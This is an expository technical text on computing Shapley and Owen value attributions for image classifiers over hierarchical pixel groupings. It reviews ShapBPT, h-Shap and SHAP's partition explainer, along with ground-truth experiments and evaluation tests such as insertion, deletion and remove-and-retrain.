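The Owen value can violate group symmetry. Suppose the groups are {1, 2} and {3}, and the output is 1 only when pixels 1 and 3 are both visible. While pixel 3 is hidden, neither pixel 1 nor pixel 2 affects the output, so group symmetry requires them to score the same. But their Owen values are 1/2 and 0, because pixel 1 changes the output when pixel 3 is visible and pixel 2 never does. Owen's own symmetry axiom considers all coalitions, so it allows these two pixels to score differently.

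The four conditions can also force misleading scores. When the image is a single group of two pixels and v(∅) = 0, linearity makes each pixel's score a weighted sum of v({1}), v({2}) and v({1, 2}). The group dummy axiom rules out any weight on v({1}) or v({2}), and the other conditions then make each score v({1, 2})/2. Pixel 2 therefore gets half the credit even if the classifier's output depends only on pixel 1.

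The conditions also don't determine a unique rule when there are several groups, because they don't require symmetry between groups. For example, if every group contains one pixel, the Shapley value satisfies all four conditions, but so does scoring pixels by revealing them in a single fixed order.

The Owen value already gives credit to redundant pixels under Owen's axioms, so Zhou and colleagues' practical method doesn't need the new ones.

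### Calculating the scores with a tree of regions

An exact calculation is still impractical with one level of groups, because the formula for a pixel in a 5,000-pixel object covers every subset of the other 4,999 pixels. The usual solution is to divide the groups repeatedly into smaller ones, so that the image forms a tree of regions. Winter extended the Owen value to nested groups in 1989, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* gives "Winter values" as another name for the resulting scores.

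The calculation is simplest when every region splits into two. Let A be a region, and let Q be the set of pixels outside A that are already visible. If A splits into A₁, which contains pixel i, and A₂, Rashid and colleagues use this rule:

Ωᵢ(Q, A) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q, A₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ A₂, A₁)

Half of the weight goes to the case in which A₂ is still masked when A₁ appears, and half to the case in which A₂ is already visible. If A doesn't split, its pixels share its effect equally:

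Ωᵢ(Q, A) = [ v(Q ∪ A) − v(Q) ] / |A|

The calculation starts with the whole image as A and nothing in Q.

Suppose an image has four regions of 100 pixels each. The tree groups the head with the body and the lead with the grass. The classifier outputs 1 when the head, body and lead are all visible, and ignores the grass.

1. Run the classifier on the blank image and the full image. The outputs are 0 and 1, so the tree has a total of 1 to divide.
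2. Split the image into its two sides and run the classifier on each side alone. Both outputs are 0. Each side adds 0 if it appears first and 1 if it appears second, so each scores 1/2.
3. Split the side with the lead and grass. When the head and body are masked, neither region has any effect. When they are visible, the lead adds 1 whether or not the grass is already there, and the grass adds nothing. The lead therefore scores 1/2 and the grass 0.
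4. Split the other side in the same way. The head and body score 1/4 each.

If the calculation stopped after the second step, the lead and grass would each get 1/4, half of their combined 1/2, because they have the same number of pixels. The next split corrects this, since the grass doesn't affect the classifier's output.

The full calculation uses 12 of the 16 possible coalitions. It leaves out the four that combine one region from each side, such as the head with the lead.

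#### The budget and the even spread

The user sets the maximum number of times the program may run the classifier. Each time the program splits a region A into halves A₁ and A₂, with surroundings Q visible, it needs two new outputs, v(Q ∪ A₁) and v(Q ∪ A₂). It already has v(Q) and v(Q ∪ A) from earlier steps. The split produces four smaller tasks, one for each half with the other half masked or visible, and each task has half the weight of the original. When the program reaches the limit, it spreads the effect of every unsplit region equally over its pixels.

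The scores add up to the right total wherever the program stops, because the four smaller tasks together divide the same effect as the original task. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the program has found the important pixels.

SHAP's *Partition explainer*, a notebook in the software's documentation, describes this as leaving credit on internal nodes of the tree. It recommends the approach for images and text, where a connected piece of the input can be a meaningful unit, but warns that it can be undesirable for tabular data.

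Rashid and colleagues describe two rules for choosing the next split. In the main text, the program splits the region whose pixels have the largest total score. This concentrates the budget on regions that appear important, but it can miss a region in which positive and negative effects cancel. For example, the pair of pixels with scores of 1/2 and −1/2 has a total of zero, so it would have low priority and might appear as two zeros on the map. The pseudocode in the appendix instead orders the tasks by weight, which halves with every split, so the program works through the tree level by level.

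#### Why the cost grows as 4ᵈ

Every level of the tree doubles the number of regions and also doubles the number of surroundings in which the program must test each one. If a(d) is the number of classifier runs for a balanced tree of depth d, not counting the blank and full images, then:

a(d) = 4a(d − 1) + 2 = (2/3)(4ᵈ − 1)

(The closed form in the appendix has d − 1 in place of d, which doesn't change the rate of growth.)

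| Depth | Regions at the lowest level | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 42 |
| 5 | 32 | 682 |
| 8 | 256 | 43,690 |
| 16 | 65,536 | about 2.9 billion |

The last row corresponds to single pixels in a 256 × 256 image. SHAP's documentation describes the computation as quadratic, which is consistent with the table, where doubling the number of pixels adds one level and quadruples the number of runs. Quadratic growth is far slower than 2ⁿ, but scoring every pixel of an ordinary photograph still takes far too many runs to be practical.

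SHAP's Coalition Explainer accepts trees with more than two branches at each split, but the work at a split grows as 2ᴷ for K branches. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a balanced tree with L levels and n branches at every split needs 2ⁿᴸ evaluations. For a 224 × 224 image and five levels, n is about 8.7, which gives roughly 13 trillion evaluations.

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, by Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), presents h-Shap, a method that needs less computation. It divides the image into quadrants, calculates their four Shapley values and repeats this only inside quadrants that score above a threshold. Each calculation runs the classifier on 16 coalitions of quadrants. A 256 × 256 image has eight levels of quadrants, so if only one pixel is important, h-Shap needs at most 128 runs.

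The saving depends on assuming that the classifier outputs 1 whenever at least one important pixel is visible, and 0 otherwise. Teneggi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the exact Shapley values under this assumption, which is plausible for finding an infected cell in a blood smear. But the method fails if a classifier needs both a dog's head in one quadrant and its body in another. Both quadrants score 1/2 in the first game. Each smaller game then masks everything outside its quadrant, so every part inside scores zero and the search finds nothing.

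### How the tree affects the scores

According to SHAP's documentation, if the tree groups correlated features together, they receive the total credit they would have had as a group, so that total doesn't depend on how the classifier responds when only some of them are masked. This is correct for a region that appears in the tree, because dividing it further changes the scores of its pixels but not their sum. However, the program does have to mask parts of the region to divide the total among its pixels.

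The total also depends on the region's position in the tree. Suppose a classifier needs a dog, grass and sky, and each is one region. The table gives their scores under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Dog | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate groups | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Dog on one side, grass and sky on the other | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Dog and grass on one side, sky on the other | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

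The dog has the same outline in every row, but its score can double when the background regions move to a different branch. In the last two rows, each split above a region halves that region's score because the classifier needs something on both sides of the split.

A feature's Shapley value can lie outside the range between its effect with everything else masked and its effect with everything else visible. When any two of the head, body and lead suffice, for example, the lead adds nothing to a blank image or to the head and body together, but its Shapley value is 1/3. The *California Demo* therefore relies on a bound that doesn't hold in general when it suggests that scores from a tree stay close to Shapley values because the calculation includes both effects.

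#### Rectangular halves

SHAP's Partition Explainer can use any tree of pixel groups, but the version that halves rectangles cuts them based only on the image's dimensions. An object that crosses the middle of the image never forms a region of its own, so its pixel scores may not add up to the score it would get if its pixels were merged into one feature.

The cuts can also give different scores to pixels that the classifier treats alike. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only when all 100 pixels of a dog are present, whatever the background, so each dog pixel has a Shapley value of 0.01. If the first cut leaves 10 of those pixels on the left and 90 on the right, each side of the image gets 1/2. The dog's pixels then score 0.05 on average on the left and about 0.006 on the right, even after the program has split every region down to single pixels.

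#### Regions of similar colour

Rashid and colleagues designed ShapBPT to make the tree follow the picture. They use a binary partition tree, a structure that researchers originally developed for representing images at several scales. The program begins with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance:

distance = (squared colour range) × area × √perimeter

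All three quantities describe the region that the merger would create. The squared colour range is the sum, over the colour channels, of the squared difference between the highest and lowest values. Doubling the range in every channel therefore quadruples the distance, while doubling the area only doubles it. The area term keeps the tree from becoming too unbalanced, and the perimeter term discourages ragged shapes.

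After n − 1 mergers, the n pixels form one region, and the program can split it again from the top using the recursive rule. The aim is to reach the important regions in fewer splits, since each extra level adds a lot of computation. The method is based on the idea that areas of similar colour and coherent shape are likely to have similar Shapley values.

That idea concerns only the image. A black-and-white cow has a large colour range, so its white patches may merge with a pale sky before they merge with its black patches. The cow then never forms a single region, although further splits can still separate it from the sky. ShapBPT uses the classifier's outputs to decide where to split, but the tree is complete before the classifier runs.

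#### Edges and the classifier's own scores

Zhou and colleagues also use the classifier to build the tree. They smooth the image, find its edges with the standard Canny method, and treat each area enclosed by edges as a segment. They run the classifier on each segment alone, with the rest of the image set to an average value, and merge neighbouring segments whose outputs are similar. Repeating this produces a tree of larger and larger segments, typically with four or five levels.

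The aim is to satisfy a condition called the positive T-property: if the classifier assigns a segment to a class, it must also assign any larger segment containing that one to the same class. For example, a classifier that labels a dog's face alone as "dog" should also label the face and body together as "dog". Rectangular cuts can break this rule when a larger rectangle adds confusing background.

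The proof that the edge-based tree satisfies the rule assumes that a merged segment's output is roughly the average of its parts' outputs. An ordinary classifier needn't behave this way. Suppose two segments each produce an output of 1 alone but 0 together. Their individual outputs are identical, so the method favours merging them, but the merged segment breaks the rule.

Similar outputs also don't show that two segments belong to the same object. If a classifier needs both the head and the body of a dog, it outputs 0 for either one alone, and also for a patch of grass. Comparing these outputs gives no reason to merge the head with the body rather than with the grass. The head and body are linked by their interaction, which doesn't appear in their separate outputs.

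The merging objective adds up the differences in output between merged segments. It is smallest when the program merges nothing, so a separate threshold has to determine how far the merging goes. Calculating the Owen value doesn't require the T-property, because the formula and Owen's axioms apply to any division into groups.

#### Why Segment Anything doesn't supply a tree

A segmentation model such as Segment Anything can outline whole objects, but its automatic mask generator produces a flat list of proposed objects that the Owen calculation can't use directly as regions. Rashid and colleagues explain that the masks can overlap, that they may not cover the whole image, and that the list doesn't identify any mask as part of another.

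Suppose one mask covers a rider and saddle, and another covers the horse and the same saddle. The masks overlap, but neither contains the other. If they were separate players, revealing the rider's mask would also reveal part of the horse's. The Owen value requires groups with no pixels in common, and a tree also requires every smaller region to lie wholly inside a larger one.

An existing method, Explain Any Concept, calculates Shapley values for a flat set of these masks. It needs no tree, but it can't refine a mask that misses an important detail.

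Rashid and colleagues suggest converting the masks into a tree. A program could paint the masks onto the image from largest to smallest, with each pixel keeping only the last label it receives. It could then merge neighbouring regions step by step. Painting an ear over a dog leaves two regions, the ear and the rest of the dog, so the program would have to merge them to recover the whole dog. If some regions had more than two parts, the program could use the general version of the recursive rule, which averages over all the orders in which the parts can appear. Rashid and colleagues leave building and testing such a tree to future work.

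## Experiments in which the right answer is known

The games so far have been small enough to solve by hand. A trained network is harder to check because nobody can look up which pixels the network uses together. Some researchers therefore fix part of the answer in advance, either by choosing the function a network has to learn or by putting a known shape or marker into its images.

### Recovering groups planted in a function

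Zheng and colleagues trained networks to reproduce 20 functions whose interactions they had chosen. Each function is a weighted sum of products of variables that are either 0 or 1, such as 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅. A product contributes only when all its variables are 1, so this example has two interactions. They then tested three kinds of group:

- True groups: at least one interaction contains the whole group, and none contains only part of it. In the example, {x₁, x₂} is a true group.
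- Partly true groups: some interactions contain the whole group and others only part of it. Adding a term x₂x₆ would make {x₁, x₂} partly true.
- False groups: interactions contain parts of the group but never all of it, as with {x₁, x₄}.

Their three measures build on their decomposition of a pixel's Shapley value. Let U be the part that comes from interactions containing the whole group G, and V the part from interactions that contain the pixel but not all of G. The first measure is:

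R = |U| / (|U| + |V|)

Positive and negative interactions can cancel inside U or V, which distorts R. The other two measures avoid this by using the strength of each interaction, W(T) = |I_and(T)| + |I_or(T)|. R′ is calculated for one pixel i and Q for the whole group:

R′ = [ sum of W(T)/|T| over every T containing G ] / [ sum of W(T)/|T| over every T containing i ]

Q = [ sum of W(T) × |G|/|T| over every T containing G ] / [ sum of W(T) × |T ∩ G|/|T| over every T that overlaps G ]

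R, R′ and Q all range from 0 to 1. In the earlier game, where any two of the head, body and lead suffice, the head and body have an R of 0.25 but an R′ and a Q of 0.7 when only AND interactions are used. R is lower because the pair's positive interaction partly cancels the negative interaction among all three parts.

The table gives the averages for the trained networks.

| Type of group | R | R′ | Q |
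|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Partly true | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| False | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

This is good evidence that the measures can recover planted interactions from a trained network. However, a true group need not be a whole object. If a classifier needs a dog's head, body and lead, the head and lead form a true group just as the head and body do. Q is 1 for both pairs, so the measures can't distinguish the dog from its lead.

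They can also miss an object that the classifier recognises from many different parts. In the 60-of-100 game, AND interactions alone give the object a Q of less than one in a trillion, even though only the object affects the output. Zheng and colleagues' sparser mix of AND and OR interactions might give a different value, but their experiment doesn't test redundant objects because all 20 of its functions are sums of products.

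#### Digits and small photographs

The same measures separated groups less sharply in language models, where nobody had planted the interactions. In a BERT-large model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.743. The pair "rivaling blair", which contains only half of the film title *Blair Witch*, still had a Q of 0.425.

Zheng and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They divided each image into 8 × 8 regions and picked ten by hand. Some were neighbouring regions that together showed something recognisable, such as a horse's head, and others were random. The recognisable groups scored high on all three measures and the random groups scored low. Zheng and colleagues plot these results for individual images and give no averages.

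The right answer here is a human judgement about which pixels belong together, since the actual interactions between pixels in the networks are unknown. The pixels' closeness could also explain much of the difference, because convolutional filters combine neighbouring pixels whether or not they belong to the same object. A harder test would compare the horse's head with an equally compact group of pixels that straddles the horse's outline.

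### An ideal model without interactions

Rashid and colleagues removed the network altogether in one of their experiments, which they call E2. They took 574 photographs with outlined objects and replaced the classifier with a formula:

v(S) = |S ∩ G| / |G|

Here G is the set of the object's pixels, so the output is the visible share of the object. Adding an object pixel raises the output by 1/|G| in every coalition, and adding a background pixel never changes it. The pixels don't interact, so grouping can't change the true totals. Every object pixel has a Shapley value and an Owen value of 1/|G|, and the merged object scores 1.

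Any difference between two methods that estimate these values must therefore come from approximation. Suppose the object has 1,000 pixels, and a program reaches its computation limit before splitting a region of 200 pixels, half of them in the object. The program gives the region the correct total of 0.1 but spreads it evenly, so each pixel gets 0.0005. That is half the correct score for the object pixels and too much for the background pixels. A region entirely inside or outside the object has no such error.

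Rashid and colleagues compared their colour-based tree with SHAP's, which splits the image into rectangular halves, at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. The colour-based tree scored better at every budget. This supports their claim that a tree built from regions of similar colour reaches an object's outline in fewer splits.

They describe E2 as fully unbiased, though they accept that it is less realistic than a deep network. It is unbiased in the sense that the right answer is exact, but that answer is always the object's outline, which favours a method designed to follow outlines. A classifier that responded only to a square patch in the middle of a dog's face might favour the rectangles. Because the model has no interactions, E2 also can't test whether an object's merged score describes a classifier better than the scores of the object's pixels do.

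### A marker whose effect changes sign

Nagarajan and colleagues planted a correlation in the training data instead of a function. The red marker described earlier was on every dog picture but only some cat pictures, so it became associated with dogs. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), and studied the "cat" logit for cat pictures with the marker.

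Formally, a part D is a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the complete image lowers the logit by at least some positive number γ:

v(N) − v(N∖D) ≤ −γ

The definition allows D to raise the logit when less of the image is visible, so its Shapley value can still be positive.

#### The least core

The least core divides v(N) differently. Write x(S) for the total score of the players in S. The scores must add up to v(N), and no coalition may fall short of its own output by more than ε, where ε is zero or more and as small as possible:

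x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every S

The table describes a toy classifier with a cat's head, its body and a marker.

| Visible parts | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| marker | 2 |
| head or body | 4 |
| head or body, with marker | 6 |
| head and body | 10 |
| all three | 9 |

The marker adds 2 to the blank image, 2 to either part of the cat and −1 to the whole cat. Its Shapley value, the average over all orders in which the head, body and marker can be added, is 1. In the least core, the head and body together must get at least 10 − ε. The total is 9, so the marker can get at most ε − 1. The marker alone produces 2, so it must get at least 2 − ε. The smallest ε that satisfies both conditions is 1.5, which gives the marker 0.5.

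The same reasoning caps any part's score at v(N) − v(N∖D) + ε, where v(N) − v(N∖D) is the part's effect on the complete image. The least core doesn't always determine every score. In this example, the head can get anything from 4 to 4.5, and the body gets the rest of their combined 8.5. Calculating the least core exactly requires a condition for every coalition, so Nagarajan and colleagues sampled 6,400 coalitions per image.

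#### Results for the marker

For each network, the experiment used only 100 cat pictures, selected because the marker's average effect changed sign. On average, the marker raised the logit in the 20% of sampled coalitions with the weakest evidence for a cat and lowered it in the 20% with the strongest. The averages therefore show how large the reversal was in these pictures, but not how common it is.

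| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Marker's average effect, weakest evidence | 0.351 | 0.917 |
| Marker's average effect, strongest evidence | −0.373 | −1.331 |
| Average Shapley value of a marker patch | 0.220 | 0.419 |
| Average least-core score of a marker patch | 0.041 | −0.221 |

The patch scores come from the 74 and 80 pictures in which the marker covered at least 40% of some patch.

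In another test, they treated the marker as one player and varied how much of the rest of the image was visible. The next table gives the merged marker's average contribution minus its total least-core score.

| Chance that each other patch is visible | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.457 | 1.742 |
| 35% | 0.243 | 1.208 |
| 50% | 0.091 | 0.610 |
| 65% | −0.030 | 0.132 |
| 80% | −0.145 | −0.093 |

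The least-core score is the same in every row, so the change comes entirely from the marker's contribution. That contribution fell by about 0.60 in ResNet-50 and 1.84 in ViT-B/16 between the first row and the last. The merged marker's Shapley value, which weights every number of visible patches equally, exceeded the least-core score by 0.138 in ResNet-50 and 0.703 in ViT-B/16.

In this experiment, merging the marker's patches into one player didn't remove the reversal, since the marker still helped in some coalitions and hurt in others. The figures don't show whether merging raised or lowered the marker's Shapley value, because the patch scores are averages per patch, while the merged score covers the whole marker.

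Nagarajan and colleagues think the higher Shapley scores give the marker too much credit, but whether they do depends on the question being asked. They acknowledge that a part may be real evidence for a class when little else is visible, and that a method focused on nearly complete images would miss this. For someone who only wants to know whether the marker helps in the actual picture, removing the whole marker once is a direct test.

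#### Distractors in ordinary photographs

In the same study, Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for contextual distractors in Salient ImageNet, a collection in which people judged whether features belonged to the main object. They kept features that most judges placed outside the object and located them with two separate image programs. They selected regions that raised the logit when other evidence was weak and lowered it when that evidence was strong. For comparison, they chose 200 randomly placed regions for each network that affected the output without this reversal.

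| Network and type of region | Total Shapley value | Total least-core score | Regions with a higher Shapley total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 354 distractors | 2.338 | 1.262 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, random regions | 0.614 | 0.838 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16, 108 distractors | 2.177 | 1.645 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16, random regions | 1.810 | 1.959 | 40.5% |

For the stove described earlier, the fire's patches had a total Shapley value of 3.60 but a least-core score of 0.85. In a picture of a flagpole, adding the flag to one coalition lowered the logit from 9.87 to 7.05. The flag still had a total Shapley value of 3.76, compared with a least-core score of 1.77.

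The higher Shapley totals for distractors agree with the theory, but nobody knows the right scores for these photographs. The selection also favours this result, because it picks regions whose effect falls as evidence accumulates, and the least core limits a region's score by its effect on the complete photograph. The definition of a distractor requires the region to lower the logit of the complete photograph, but the selection rule uses sampled coalitions and doesn't require this. Nagarajan and colleagues caution that the figures describe the selected regions and not ImageNet photographs in general.

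### Known shapes on correlated backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested what correlation in the background does to attribution maps. Their 64 × 64 images contain T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four blocks. There are four tasks:

- The network tells a T from an L, each in its own fixed place.
- The task is the same, but the shape multiplies the background's brightness instead of adding to it.
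- The T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.
- Both shapes are present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign (both bright or both dark) or opposite signs.

The background is independent noise, the same kind of noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels are correlated, or a grey photograph. The tests covered 16 attribution methods, including four that approximate Shapley values: sampling, Kernel SHAP, Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP. These four used a baseline of zeros. One measure was the share of a map's total absolute score that fell on the shapes.

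In most cases, the maps were worse with smoothed backgrounds than with independent noise, most clearly for shapes in random positions. With smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge filter that ignores the classifier beat nearly all the methods on the third and fourth tasks. Clark and colleagues present the results as box plots and don't single out a best method.

The strength of the shapes changed along with the correlation, because the researchers adjusted it so that the networks reached at least 80% accuracy. For shapes in random positions, the shape had a weight of 0.575 against independent noise but only 0.375 against smoothed noise. Fainter shapes may therefore explain some of the largest drop. The task with both shapes gives a cleaner comparison, because its weight was 0.1 with both kinds of noise.

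#### Why a background pixel can get a score

Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to suppressor variables. A suppressor carries no information about the class by itself, but it helps the classifier remove noise from a pixel that does. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example in which an object pixel contains a signal plus some disturbance, such as the lighting, and a background pixel contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the background pixel from the object pixel recovers the signal exactly.

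If the signal is 1 and the disturbance is 3, the object pixel is 4, the background pixel is 3, and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, their Shapley values are 4 and −3, so only 4/7 (57%) of the total absolute score falls on the object. The pixels don't interact, so merging them gives one score equal to the sum of their separate scores, 1.

The score of −3 correctly describes the classifier, which subtracts the background pixel. *XAI-TRIS* counts it as an error because Clark and colleagues require an important pixel to be associated with the class. Their right answer describes the data rather than the trained network. They argue, reasonably, that users often expect this from a map, but a poor result on their test doesn't show that a Shapley value misdescribes the classifier.

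Conditional removal can still give the suppressor a nonzero score, though a smaller one. If the signal and the disturbance are independent and have the same normal distribution centred on zero, the object pixel gets 1.5 and the background pixel, which is the suppressor, gets −0.5.

#### Two attempts to remove the effect

In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried removing the correlations between pixels by whitening the images before training. Whitening mixes the pixels so that the resulting values are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The team applied five transforms, some of which only approximately whiten the data, to an 8 × 8 version of the images and trained new networks on the results.

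Three of the transforms restored the average maps to nearly the quality seen with independent noise. The other two helped less, and the improvement varied across methods. Maps from Gradient SHAP became more concentrated on the shapes. But whitening changes the classifier as well as the map, because each new network learns from different inputs. Each whitened pixel is also a mixture of original pixels, so its score doesn't belong entirely to one place in the original image.

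The same study uses a two-pixel model from earlier work by Rick Wilming and colleagues to show why training produces suppressors. The best linear classifier uses an uninformative pixel whenever its noise is correlated with the noise in the informative one. If the noise is equally strong in both pixels and the correlation is 0.9, the uninformative pixel's weight is −0.9 times the informative pixel's.

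Gjølbye and colleagues correct the attribution map without changing the classifier. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from a linear approximation of the classifier near one image, such as the one LIME or Kernel SHAP produces. It then measures how strongly each input varies with that approximation's output across similar training images. A suppressor that affects the output but doesn't vary with it gets a score near zero.

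They demonstrate this with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the class depends on whether the signals s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The ideal classifier uses x₃ to cancel the disturbance d. Kernel SHAP gave x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. The classifier's score, before it is converted to a class, is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which has no interactions among all three inputs. With a baseline of zero, merging x₁ and x₂ therefore wouldn't change the Shapley value of x₃.

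PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods on the two harder *XAI-TRIS* tasks it was tried on, although edge filters matched or beat it for shapes in random positions on smoothed backgrounds. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against the known shapes in validation images. This made the comparison fairer, but such tuning is impossible for photographs without a known answer.

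### What planted answers can show about grouping

Experiments with a known answer are most useful for exposing failures. If a program can't recover an exact score in E2, or a measure can't detect a product that the experimenters wrote themselves, there is little reason to trust it on a photograph. Success is weaker evidence, because each experiment controls only part of what matters in a real classifier.

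None of these experiments compares an object's merged score with the sum of its pixels' scores in a trained image classifier whose interactions were fixed in advance. One could test this by training a network on images whose class depends jointly on two parts of a shape and a background marker, since merging affects only interactions between multiple parts of an object and something outside it. One would also need to check that the network had learned the intended rule and not an easier one.

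Masking is another obstacle. Setting a variable to 0 in Zheng and colleagues' functions gives another ordinary input, but greying out half a horse gives an image unlike most photographs. A measure that finds the right interactions in those functions may pick up the network's response to grey patches when it is applied to images.

Gjølbye and colleagues also tested brain scans with artificial lesions, which have softer edges and more complicated backgrounds than the *XAI-TRIS* images. The edge filters that had done so well on the T and L shapes failed in the examples they show. PatternLocal's maps followed the lesions better, but only as closely as the superpixels allowed. Its success may depend on the scans being aligned, so that the same position shows roughly the same anatomy in every image. Gjølbye and colleagues warn that this may not hold in natural photographs, where an object can appear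 anywhere.

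## Tests on trained image classifiers

For ordinary photographs and trained classifiers, researchers have to judge attribution maps indirectly. They mostly use insertion and deletion tests, retraining without the highest-scoring pixels, overlap with the object's outline, and people's preferences. All of these can favour smooth or object-shaped maps for reasons that have little to do with the classifier.

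### Insertion and deletion tests

An insertion test starts with a fully masked image and reveals the pixels in order of their scores, highest first. A deletion test starts with the complete image and masks the pixels in the same order. The result of each test is the area under the curve of the classifier's output. If S_q is the fraction q of the pixels with the highest scores, Rashid and colleagues write the two areas as:

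Insertion area = ∫ v(S_q) dq, for q from 0 to 1

Deletion area = ∫ v(N∖S_q) dq, for q from 0 to 1

They rescale the outputs to run from 0 to 1. A good map then has a large insertion area and a small deletion area.

Suppose the object in the 60-of-100 game sits in an image of 1,000 pixels. If a map ranks all the object's pixels first, the output reaches 1 after 6% of the image's pixels are inserted, so the insertion area is 0.94. In the deletion test, the output falls to 0 when the 41st pixel is removed, so the deletion area is about 0.04. A random ranking gets about 0.41 on both tests.

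These tests use only the order of the pixels' scores, not their size. In the toy game where a classifier needs a dog's head, body and lead, every ranking of the parts gives the same two areas. The tests therefore can't show whether the head and body together should score 2/3, as separate parts, or 1/2, as a merged player.

The order also determines what the masked images look like. Early in an insertion test, a speckled map reveals scattered pixels, while a smoothed version of the same map reveals a few solid patches. A classifier is more likely to recognise the patches, so smoothing alone can raise the area under the insertion curve. Khakzar and colleagues point out that in a deletion test, the output may drop only because the training images had no holes like those left by the removed pixels.

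Deletion areas are also hard to compare between classifiers. You et al. note that the deletion test favours models that use few features, regardless of how accurate the explanation is. If a classifier in the 1,000-pixel example needed one particular pixel, a perfect map would have a deletion area of 0.001, compared with 0.04 for the 60-of-100 classifier.

### Removing pixels and retraining

The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) trains a new network on images with holes, so the holes are no longer unfamiliar. Researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels from every image, retrain, and measure accuracy, repeating this for several fractions of removed pixels. If accuracy stays high, the map gave low scores to some useful pixels, so a smaller area under the curve of accuracy against fraction removed is better.

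The retrained network may not use the same pixels as the original. If a classifier uses only the first of two identical pixels, a correct map gives that pixel all the credit. But once that pixel is removed, the retrained network can learn to use the second, so accuracy doesn't fall and the correct map would fail the remove-and-retrain test.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in photographs, because neighbouring pixels are correlated. A retrained network can often make up for scattered missing pixels by using the ones beside them, but it can't easily make up for a missing region. This gives smooth maps an advantage even if they are no more accurate about the original classifier.

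The shape of the holes can also carry information. You et al. trained a network to guess an image's class from only the outline of the patches that an attribution method had selected. With outlines from one method, FullGrad, the network was right 13.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. They ran this test to check whether their own method leaked class information, but the result suggests that a retrained network could also learn from the shape of the holes.

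### Outlines and preferences

Some datasets come with outlines drawn around the objects. If A is the set of highlighted pixels and G is the set inside the outline, their overlap is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G|

Rashid and colleagues highlight the top fraction q of the pixels and vary q from 0 to 1. They report the highest IoU reached (max-IoU) and the area under the IoU curve (AU-IoU). AU-IoU depends on the object's size even for a perfect map, which would score about 0.47 if the object covers a quarter of the image and 0.28 if it covers a tenth.

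Outlines show where the object is but not which pixels the classifier uses. If a classifier recognises dogs only by their faces, and the face is a fifth of the dog's area, a map that highlights exactly the face has an IoU of 0.2, while one that highlights the whole dog has an IoU of 1. For this reason, Khakzar and colleagues warn that such tests can penalise a correct method.

Rashid and colleagues reply that a mismatch shouldn't bias the comparison because every method is tested on the same images. But the test still favours methods designed to follow outlines, as their artificial experiment did.

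A map can look like the object without depending on the trained network. Guided backpropagation, a method that modifies the gradients as they pass through the network, produces crisp, recognisable pictures of the input, and it produces much the same pictures when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. Khakzar and colleagues ran this check on their own method and report that its maps changed, as an explanation of the network should.

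People's preferences have a similar weakness, because a viewer can judge whether a map is clear and highlights what a person would look at, but usually doesn't know what the classifier used.

### From pixels to patches and neurons

In the 2018 comparison mentioned earlier, Marco Ancona and colleagues found that removing patches gave more meaningful maps than removing single pixels. But neighbouring pixels in a patch share one measurement, so patch maps would tend to be smoother whatever the classifier did.

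Khakzar and colleagues went on to compare pixels with neurons, on the theory that a neuron responds to a group of correlated pixels. Their main method has three steps:

1. Estimate each neuron's contribution to the output with Integrated Gradients, using zero activity as the baseline.
2. Keep the neurons with the largest contributions (30% of them in ResNet-50) and freeze all the others at their current values.
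3. Calculate the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, passing only through the neurons that remain.

They compared the result with Integrated Gradients applied directly to pixels and with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM is a popular method that combines the responses of a network's last convolutional layer into a coarse, smooth heatmap, without using Shapley values. The remove-and-retrain test took 105 training runs, so they limited it to CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. A second test masked the lowest-scoring pixels first and measured how much the output changed. Lower values are better in every column.

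| Method | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Retraining, Birdsnap | Lowest first, Birdsnap | Lowest first, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 | 0.090 | 0.041 |
| Integrated Gradients on neurons | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| The neuron map, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

The neuron maps did much better than the pixel maps, but the two methods differ in more than grouping. The pixel method uses an image as its baseline and maps estimated contributions, while the neuron method uses zero neural activity as its baseline and maps a gradient through part of the network.

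Smoothness is another possible explanation. On CIFAR-10, smoothing the neuron map lowered its retraining area by 0.050, which is 30% of the improvement from pixels to neurons. The tables don't include a smoothed pixel map, which would be the obvious control. Grad-CAM nearly ties with the neuron maps, which also fits this explanation, and Khakzar and colleagues think its smooth heatmaps help it in the retraining test.

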